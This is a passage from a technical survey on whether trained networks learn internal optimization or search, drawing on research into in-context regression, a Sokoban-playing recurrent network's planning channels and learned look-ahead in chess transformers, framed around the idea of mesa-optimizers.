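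A small eight-layer transformer learned this for three steps and failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 reached seven when Xu and colleagues gave it examples in the prompt and turned off its written reasoning. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, eight layers are enough for 33 steps, but tokens in that network can also attend to later tokens, which those in the small transformer cannot.

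Models seem to have more trouble discovering a multi-step method during training than carrying it out. Language models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter branches could solve problems with up to eight. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps from the end of the branch back to the centre, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Gradually removing the written steps during training then let the small transformer solve six-step problems with two branches in a single pass.

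Star graphs are an imperfect test of search because only one route leads from the end of a branch back to the centre, so a network that traces this route never has to compare alternatives. The results still show how hard it is for gradient descent to assemble a long internal calculation when partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described.

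## In-context regression: a stored set of tasks or a general algorithm

Linear regression is a more favourable case for training than star graphs, because every step of gradient descent, including the first, improves the prediction. Researchers can also calculate the best possible answer and compare a trained network's answer with it.

The usual set-up comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each sequence has its own hidden list of coefficients, w, which defines a task. A transformer reads pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of numbers and y is w·x, the sum of the entries of x weighted by w, sometimes with noise added. It then reads a new x and has to predict its y. The pairs are the context. The network's parameters stay fixed while it reads, so anything it works out about w exists only in its activations. (Prior-fitted networks apply the same recipe to scientific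 and tabular data.)

With 20 coefficients and no noise, 20 examples determine w exactly. Least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, then predicts perfectly. The trained transformer's error, divided by the number of coefficients, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Looking up similar training tasks could not have given such accurate answers, so the network must have learned some method of estimation, though these results don't show which one.

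### One attention layer as one gradient step

An influential answer came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that the network runs gradient descent on the examples in its context. For N examples, the squared-error loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one gradient step of size η gives

w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

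and the prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each other position, then adds up the "values" from those positions, weighted by how well the keys match. Standard attention first applies softmax, which converts the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention skips this step. With x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values, it outputs Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), and its parameters can supply the factor η/N.

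Suppose the context holds two examples, x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1, so w = (2, −1). For the new input (3, 1), the right answer is 5. The new input's matches with the two examples are 3 and 1, so the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. With η = 1, the layer predicts half of this, 2.5.

In the construction, the layer also replaces each yᵢ with the part that the first step has not explained, here 1 and −0.5. A second layer does the same calculation on these remainders and adds 1.25 to the prediction, bringing it to 3.75. A third layer brings it to 4.375. Each layer performs one gradient step, although the network never stores w itself.

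To test whether training produces these parameters, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on tasks with ten coefficients and ten noise-free examples. They compared it with one gradient step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 other tasks, the two gave almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to changes in the new input. After a simple rescaling, the trained parameters matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of parameters left the loss unchanged. When the team applied the trained layer repeatedly with a damping factor, its loss fell just as it did for gradient descent.

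This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns the parameters as well as the outputs. But few other solutions were available to the layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one layer of linear attention, one step of gradient descent gives the lowest possible training loss.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. They matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step to even out the curvature of the loss. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten numbers, two for each layer, and averaging the network's parameters with those of the construction now increased the loss. Agreement with gradient descent was also weaker with standard softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues described their trained networks as mesa-optimizers but cautioned that gradient descent might be only one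 of several mechanisms behind in-context learning.

### Other algorithms that fit the outputs

Several algorithms reach the least-squares answer, so similar outputs can support different interpretations of which one a network uses. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies networks that multiply the gradient by a matrix before each step, which adapts the step to the typical distribution of the inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method. Such methods, including Newton's method, use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and need far fewer steps than gradient descent.

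A network might also calculate the answer directly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that approximates the least-squares formula, using its normalization layers to do the division. The paper's trained network also contained some other mechanism that improved the fit.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether standard transformers have two properties of a real numerical algorithm. One is that more steps should give a more precise answer. On problems with 20 equations and five unknowns, extra layers at first improved precision more than extra steps of gradient descent would have. But models with 32 and 64 layers performed about the same, and the error levelled off at about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times larger than the error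 gradient descent can reach.

The method should also work on any problem of the same form. When Liu and colleagues made the hidden coefficients ten times larger and changed nothing else in the equations, a 12-layer transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. The squared error of gradient descent that starts from zero and takes a fixed number of steps would grow by a factor of only 100, because its predictions and the correct answers would both be ten times larger.

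Part of the reason is that gradient descent multiplies numbers, which softmax attention does imprecisely. Liu and colleagues trained networks without softmax to output a single gradient step, and reached an error of about 10⁻¹³ by applying such a network repeatedly. But they had to supply the correct step as the training target, and did not get a network to learn gradient descent from final answers alone.

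Training can sometimes improve on a method that a network has already learned. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, first taught a linear attention layer to write out successive steps of gradient descent. They then trained it only on the true coefficients. They prove that it comes to approximate the faster heavy-ball method, which adds to each step a fraction of the previous one:

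next w = w − α × gradient + β × (w − previous w)

The proof relies on specially chosen starting parameters and keeps one block of them frozen. The network also outputs each w and takes it back as input, so this optimization runs over many forward passes.

It is much less clear that any of these accounts applies to language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that real language models do not learn in context by gradient descent, while other researchers found that models learning in context behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent. As in regression, similar behaviour is weak evidence that the underlying algorithm is the same.

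### Two candidate solutions

Another line of work asks what a network has learned about the tasks themselves. Suppose that training contains only M different tasks, w₁ to w_M. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is then the posterior average:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) × Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²)

The inner sum runs over the examples in the context, and σ² is the noise variance. The answer is an average of the stored tasks, each weighted by how well it fits the examples.

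If the coefficients can instead take any values, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the best predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X has one row per example, y lists the targets, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ equal to σ² shrinks the estimate toward zero by the right amount for the noise. The formula does not use a stored set of tasks.

A small example has one coefficient, σ² = 0.25, and two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. The context has inputs 1, 2, −1 and 2, whose squares sum to 10, and the targets happen to contain no noise. Ridge regression estimates a true coefficient w as 10w/10.25.

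| True coefficient | Posterior average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 (new task) | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 3 (new task) | 1.00 | 2.93 |

The two methods give nearly the same result on the training task. On the new tasks, the posterior average puts almost all its weight on the nearest stored coefficient, no matter how clearly the examples contradict it.

On training tasks, the posterior average is more accurate than ridge regression, especially with short contexts, so training favors it even though it fails on new tasks. For example, if the true coefficient is 1 and the only example is x = 0.5 with y = 0.5, the posterior average estimates 0.76 and ridge regression estimates 0.50.

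### How many training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared trained transformers with both predictors. The tasks had eight coefficients and up to 16 examples, with σ² = 0.25. The basic experiment trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences and varied the number of different tasks between runs.

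With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the posterior average, so it did well on training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, it approached ridge regression much faster than the posterior average did.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of training without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this made the network more like the posterior average. Above the threshold, it made it more like ridge regression, even on training tasks, where the posterior average would have given a lower loss. The threshold was the same whether they increased the number of training steps or the number of sequences per step.

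One possible explanation is that the network stored the tasks imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each stored task in the posterior average with a small cloud of similar tasks, using the best possible width for the clouds. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this modified average.

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, from about 16,000 tasks for eight coefficients to about 66,000 for 32. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible coefficients. A smaller four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

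These numbers are hard to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

### How widely the tasks are spread

In that experiment the new tasks came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, so a large training set contained tasks in every direction. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead drew the training tasks from part of the space. Each task was a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, which is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks all lay within an angle φ of one fixed direction, forming a cap on the sphere. The researchers trained twelve transformers, with φ from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested each on tasks in narrow bands at different distances from the centre of the cap.

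Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. The best predictor for tasks confined to the cap could not do this, because its estimates never point outside the cap. With noise in the targets, the transition moved to about 135 degrees.

A 120-degree cap covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the network had to generalize to only a small share of the tasks. Some of those tasks were still very different from the training tasks, with the farthest band at least 55 degrees from the nearest one. The transition also stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of coefficients, which suggests that the angle matters more than the share of the sphere that training covers. Nor did the transition depend on depth in networks with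 two, three and ten layers.

Another 480 networks, trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, tested how the spread of tasks interacts with their number. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Networks needed both many tasks and a wide cap to handle the whole sphere. Similar transitions appeared in a classification problem and in regression on small nonlinear networks, at angles from about 60 to 135 degrees.

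Spreading out the training tasks doesn't make up for leaving out a direction entirely. According to Goddard and colleagues, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) found that transformers fail on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. For example, if the second coefficient is always zero in training, a network can ignore the second input, and it will then fail on a new task that depends on that input. Even a narrow cap avoids this problem because it contains tasks with a small component in every direction. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that training on varied low-dimensional groups of tasks can allow generalization to regions with no training tasks.

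Training on more tasks can increase a model's error on test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a simplified linear attention model for any combination of training and test tasks. As the number of training tasks grows, the error falls if the test tasks lie mainly in directions that are common in training, but it can rise if the training and test tasks are poorly aligned. It probably rises because the model learns more precisely which directions are rare in training and adjusts its estimates accordingly.

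### Why the switch happens, and when it reverses

Training can produce the general solution even though the posterior average has a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A network that uses the posterior average has to store every task, so this solution becomes more complex as tasks are added, while ridge regression does not. Early in training, the simpler solution is preferable. The posterior average's advantage in loss adds up with every further sequence and can eventually outweigh its extra complexity.

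Suppose, for illustration, that memorizing improves the loss by 0.01 per sequence but its extra complexity adds a penalty of 1,000. Memorizing becomes the better strategy after 100,000 sequences. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty and halves the improvement, this takes 400,000 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and observed that the delay before memorizing is favored grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. With three fitted numbers, their model also predicted transformers' outputs throughout training on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns.

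The general solution can therefore be temporary. Raventós and colleagues had seen signs of this in their small network. With fewer training tasks than the threshold, its predictions on new tasks first approached those of ridge regression and later moved away from them. Above the threshold, they kept getting closer, even in runs of two million steps.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a related problem. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, and found two separate thresholds in K. The first depends on which internal circuit forms first. The time needed to learn the general method does not depend on K, so with enough chains the network learns it before it can memorize them. The second depends on the network's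 capacity. Above this threshold, the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, and it appears to keep the general method indefinitely.

Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes. The generalizing period grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ makes the period about four times longer. The capacity explanation also fits the finding that enlarging a small regression network raises its threshold.

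Two later theories describe similar behaviour in models simple enough to solve. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents generated from a limited number of topics. Above a certain number of topics, the general solution appears first and a specialised solution later replaces it. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) exactly solves the training of one linear attention layer. For tasks with D coefficients, the layer's prediction depends on D(D + 1) parameters, or 110 for ten coefficients. With fewer training tasks than parameters, many settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well, and most of them give wrong predictions on new tasks.

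A network's success on new tasks can therefore depend on when training stopped. Even if a checkpoint generalizes well, further training on the same data may make it generalize worse.

### New tasks and new inputs

A network can handle new coefficients and still fail when the inputs x come from a different distribution. Ridge regression adapts to new inputs because it computes XᵀX, which describes their spread and correlations, from the context. If the training inputs always have the same distribution, a network with few layers can instead store a correction for the typical XᵀX in its parameters, and that correction is wrong when the distribution changes.

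*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) calculates the effect for a linear attention model with L layers. With a single coefficient and very long contexts, the squared error, relative to always predicting zero, is

(1 − s′/s)^(2L)

where s is the variance of the inputs in training and s′ is the variance in the test. If s′ is 1.5 times s, eight layers reduce the error to about 0.000015. If s′ is three times s, they increase it to 65,536. Solver B in the earlier toy example failed in the same way.

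The layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained also got worse quickly on larger inputs. Gradient descent with the same fixed step size got worse just as much, which is further evidence that the layer had learned a gradient step.

New tasks are easier to handle because examples can correct a wrong assumption about w. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that its simplified transformer depends less on the training distribution of tasks as the context gets longer. The model also tolerates a change in the average input but is sensitive to changes in the inputs' variances and correlations.

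The obvious remedy is to train on more varied inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) attributes such failures to training with one fixed input distribution and explores training with many. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs to a cap while the tasks covered the whole sphere, they again found a transition, near 105 degrees, though it was less clear. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard regression tasks can adapt to the difficulty of a new task and remain robust to some distribution shifts. In its experiment, errors were similar with and without a shift.

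Passing the task-diversity transition therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to new inputs. Engineers need to vary both in training and test them separately.

### Do these networks optimize internally?

The best case for an internal optimizer here is a linear attention network with several layers. Each layer improves the prediction using the remainders yᵢ − w·xᵢ, which measure how far the current candidate w is from fitting each example. At least in the small networks whose calculations researchers have compared closely with gradient descent, this counts as internal optimization. It doesn't count as search, because these networks take gradient steps on a single candidate. The one-layer network is a borderline case, since a single step from zero is also a fixed formula.

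The evidence is weaker for standard transformers. Their precision stops improving with depth, and agreement with ridge regression shows only what they output, not how they compute it. A transition to ridge regression is evidence of a general method, but that method could be iterative or a direct calculation.

The posterior average looks more like search than ridge regression does, because its formula scores every stored task on the examples and, given enough examples, puts almost all the weight on the best one. But it fails on new tasks, so searching doesn't by itself make a solver general. A network can also give the same answers without computing those scores. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in their networks and found that the memorizing circuit built a summary of the whole sequence and used it to retrieve the right predictions. The generalizing circuit looked up what had followed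 earlier occurrences of the current state. As described, neither circuit improves a candidate step by step.

MesaNet is a useful comparison because its designers put the optimization there. In each of its attention-like layers, the network learns how to turn tokens into keys k and values v. The layer then finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ζ‖v − Φk‖² + a penalty on large Φ

over all the tokens so far, where ζ gives older tokens less weight. The solution has the same form as ridge regression, with keys as inputs and values as targets. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, compute it with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations step by step and works out each step size from the current data. The layer can stop when the remaining error is small enough, so it takes more steps on some sequences than on others. A fixed stack of trained layers cannot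 adjust in this way when the inputs change.

The researchers trained MesaNet language models with 140 million to one billion parameters. At every size, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than transformers and several recurrent networks built on the same base architecture, though transformers were better at recalling details from the context. MesaNet needed more arithmetic than the other recurrent networks, with the extra amount roughly proportional to the number of solver steps.

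MesaNet also counts as an internal optimizer, and engineers know which criterion each layer minimizes and can count the optimization steps it takes. Training still determines the keys and values that define these small regression problems. Low error on them does not guarantee a good prediction of the next word.

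## Planning found inside game-playing networks and language models

Engineers built the optimizer into MesaNet. Other researchers have investigated whether networks trained only to play a game or predict text learn to plan without a built-in planner. The most detailed account so far is of a network that plays Sokoban.

### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 10-by-10 grids with four boxes. The network learned by trial and error, guided by rewards, without a simulator for trying out moves in advance or a separate search program.

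The network's internal state has the same layout as the board. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one number per square. A layer updates each square from the values on that square and its neighbours, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same for every square. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and it carries its state over to the next move. A calculation can therefore continue past the nine layer updates of a single move, so it isn't bound by the depth limit of an ordinary forward pass.

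After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. A large feed-forward network reached 96%, and a design that simulates future moves with a learned model reached 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They thought a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They tested the use of extra time by holding the agent still at the start of a level while the network kept running. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network in 2024 and found that six idle steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit shrank slightly with more than 16 steps.

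### What the network does with the extra time

In the 2024 study, a probe decoded the direction the network would next push a box from each square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 moves ahead. The plan also became longer and more accurate during the idle steps.

The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. The network solved some levels only when given idle steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early on these levels. A greedy first push like this can block the remaining boxes.

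The trained network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts a circle and improve faster than usual while it walks. Forcing the network to stay idle for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced circles with the same number of idle steps, the network then followed its original route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. The network therefore seems to have learned to circle because circling gives the plan time to develop.

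In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) independently found plans in a network of the same design and studied how those plans form. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in several parts of the board at once. In some levels, the network began a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

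They also edited the agent's plans. In 200 specially designed levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. Edits to its internal state made it take the long route and still solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Similar edits to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random edits of about the same size worked in at most 34% of cases.

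During training, the network began to benefit reliably from idle steps only once the probes could decode its plans well. This timing links the behaviour that Guez and colleagues measured to the plans inside the network, but it doesn't show how the network constructs them.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the construction from the weights. They could read the plan from certain channels without a probe. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels of this kind, for boxes, the agent or several directions combined. The other 37 mostly hold the positions of objects, the next action, or information the researchers could not interpret.

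To test this division, they erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its values from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

Planning starts with one set of kernels that detects boxes, targets and the agent, and writes the first pieces of path at or next to them. Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. The box must be pushed right from columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network might first write "right" in column 1, where the box is, and in column 4, next to the target.

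Extension kernels then lengthen both pieces. One kind copies "right" to the next square forward from the box, and another copies it to the next square back from the target. In this example, one update fills columns 2 and 3 and completes the path. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.

A wall or other obstacle puts a negative value into the path channel. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so a blocked path weakens square by square from its blocked end until it has disappeared back to a point where another route is possible. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target went up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to a fork, and a different route replaced the blocked one. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive,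 the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in channels for moves far in the future, and in 49% of cases in channels for moves coming up soon. The rate may be lower in the short-term channels because negative values have other uses there.

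One of these uses is to choose between routes. If two short-term channels represent different directions for the same box, each suppresses the other, and only the stronger one stays active. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not involved in this suppression, so the network can store a later push from the same square in a different direction.

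Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the same competition between directions. The procedure therefore recurs across training runs, though all five networks have the same architecture.

### Does this make it an internal optimizer?

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, an internal optimizer that pursues a goal by acting in an environment. A year earlier, mostly the same group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

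These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. In 2024, the researchers looked for values for whole plans and did not find them. The path channels hold a strength for each direction on each square, so a single value for the plan might not exist.

The network meets two requirements of the 2024 definition of search. It generates several partial paths, and competition between channels selects among them. It is less clear whether the network also evaluates the paths. A wall further along a path lowers the path's strength, so strength reflects some of the path's consequences. But strength does not track the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every move and so favours short solutions.

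The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one is complete sooner. To separate speed from length, Taufeeque and colleagues used two routes to the same target, one of 7 squares and one of 13. They set the initial state so that each route was missing two squares. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route. The preference for short routes therefore comes from how the planning works rather than from a stored value.

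This matters for Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path strengths to a value function, which gives how good each action is in each situation. That comparison is reasonable, but which path wins also depends partly on speed and partly on a fixed bias toward some directions when routes are equally good.

The network fits the broader definition of an internal optimizer better, because it compares and improves candidate paths using a criterion that researchers can locate and edit. It also seems fair to call this search, at least for partial paths. The account still doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

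### A planner with a limited range

The Sokoban network can use its planning procedure on some boards larger than those in training. The last part of the original network accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so in the 2024 study Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small model that reads the next move from the network's internal state. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. The largest had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels.

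The network failed on some much simpler levels. It solved long zig-zag corridors, where there is little to decide, only up to 15 by 15 squares. On larger ones it failed no matter how many idle steps it had, although more iterations help some recurrent networks on larger mazes.

This happens because the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. On a 40-by-40 level, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. In training, the walls around each level left a playable area of only 8 by 8 squares, so the kernels never had to extend a plan very far.

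In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this without retraining by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the internal state by 1.2. The network then solved the 40-by-40 level and zig-zags of up to 25 by 25. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account reports that 1.2 worked, while at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

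A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the factor is so delicate. Suppose a path keeps 80% of its strength with each additional square.

| Factor | Strength kept per square | Strength after 15 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.5% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 54% |
| 1.4 | 112% | 547% |

With a factor of 1.2, the signal still fades with distance, but more slowly, so the network should fail again on a large enough level, as it did in the experiments. With a factor of 1.4, the signal grows with distance, which may be why the real network could no longer abandon a bad path.

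Solver C in the earlier toy example also stopped short of distant solutions, but running it for more steps fixed that. The range of the Sokoban network's iterative method depends on the strength of its learned weights, which don't change when it runs for longer. It fails because its plan doesn't reach far enough, and there is no sign that it starts to pursue a different goal.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

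A Sokoban network can keep a plan in its state from one move to the next, but a chess network that sees one position and outputs a move has only a single forward pass in which to plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network with fifteen layers and 109 million parameters, without the tree search normally used with it. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could study the activations of individual squares.

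The researchers did not expect the chess network Leela to look ahead in every position, so they collected puzzles that seemed to require it. Each puzzle had a single winning move and at least three moves in its best line, counting both players' moves. They kept the 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

They then used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's confidence in the right move fell, the original activations of that square in that layer held important information.

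One important square was the destination of the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the destinations of the first and third moves and the altered square, even the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

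One of Leela's attention heads often carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting a single attention weight in that head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such weights. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

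This is good evidence that Leela's choice of move depends on a later move, but on its own it is not evidence of search, because a network could recognize a familiar combination and represent how it continues without comparing it to alternatives. The puzzles were also unusual in that the opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move in 83% of them, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest.

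*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines of play. Patching showed that the destination of the fifth move also matters in most types of puzzle. Probes could detect the seventh move only with low accuracy, so it is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved.

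Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Corrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the first move of the other. A network that searches should switch moves when its best candidate is spoiled, so this comes closer to evidence of search than the original result does. But nobody has yet found the scores Leela would use to compare the two lines. Two sets of learned patterns, each supporting a different move, could produce the same switch.

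### A searchless chess player on unfamiliar boards

Chess also lets us compare a network that predicts moves with a program that definitely searches. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the move Stockfish rated best, using about 528 million positions that Stockfish had analyzed for around 1.5 seconds each. The network sees only the current position, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

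Before training, the researchers removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or one where a side has two bishops on the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones. For each set, the table gives the share of moves that were legal and the share that matched Stockfish's top choice or were among its top ten.

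| Positions | Legal | First choice | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with the excluded material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards with 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had learned the rules in a fairly general form, since nine in ten of its moves were legal even on the extreme boards. All of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king to check. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

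The quality of its moves is harder to judge from these numbers. A puzzle has only one good move, so a strong player will agree with Stockfish, but the start of a game has many, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may be nearly as good. The first-ten score, by contrast, is too lenient. Mészáros and colleagues note that neither Stockfish nor the network advances a pawn by only one square in the shuffled starting positions, which leaves at most 12 moves to choose from. A random choice among 12 moves would fall within a given set of ten 83% of the time, so a score of 88.8% is weak evidence that the network plays well.

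The small drop on the unfamiliar puzzles is more informative, because these also have one right answer. But they come from ordinary games and differ from the training data mainly in having an unusual piece or two. On the boards full of knights, the network appears to have almost no strategy left. These boards have dozens of legal moves, so picking one at random might match Stockfish about as often as the network does.

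Whole games give a clearer comparison. In Chess960, the rules for moving pieces and winning are the same as in standard chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The network played 500 games of each variant against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which weaken the program by adding noise to its search. The relative ratings were:

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
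|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Transformer | 88 | −110 |

The ratings in each tournament average zero, so only the differences between players' ratings are meaningful. The transformer was rated 115 points above Stockfish level 2 in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960. Its expected score against Stockfish level 2, by the usual Elo formula, fell from about 66% in standard chess to 33% in Chess960.

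The network showed no such drop on the chess server Lichess, where it played people and other programs. Its rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, a difference well within the margin of error.

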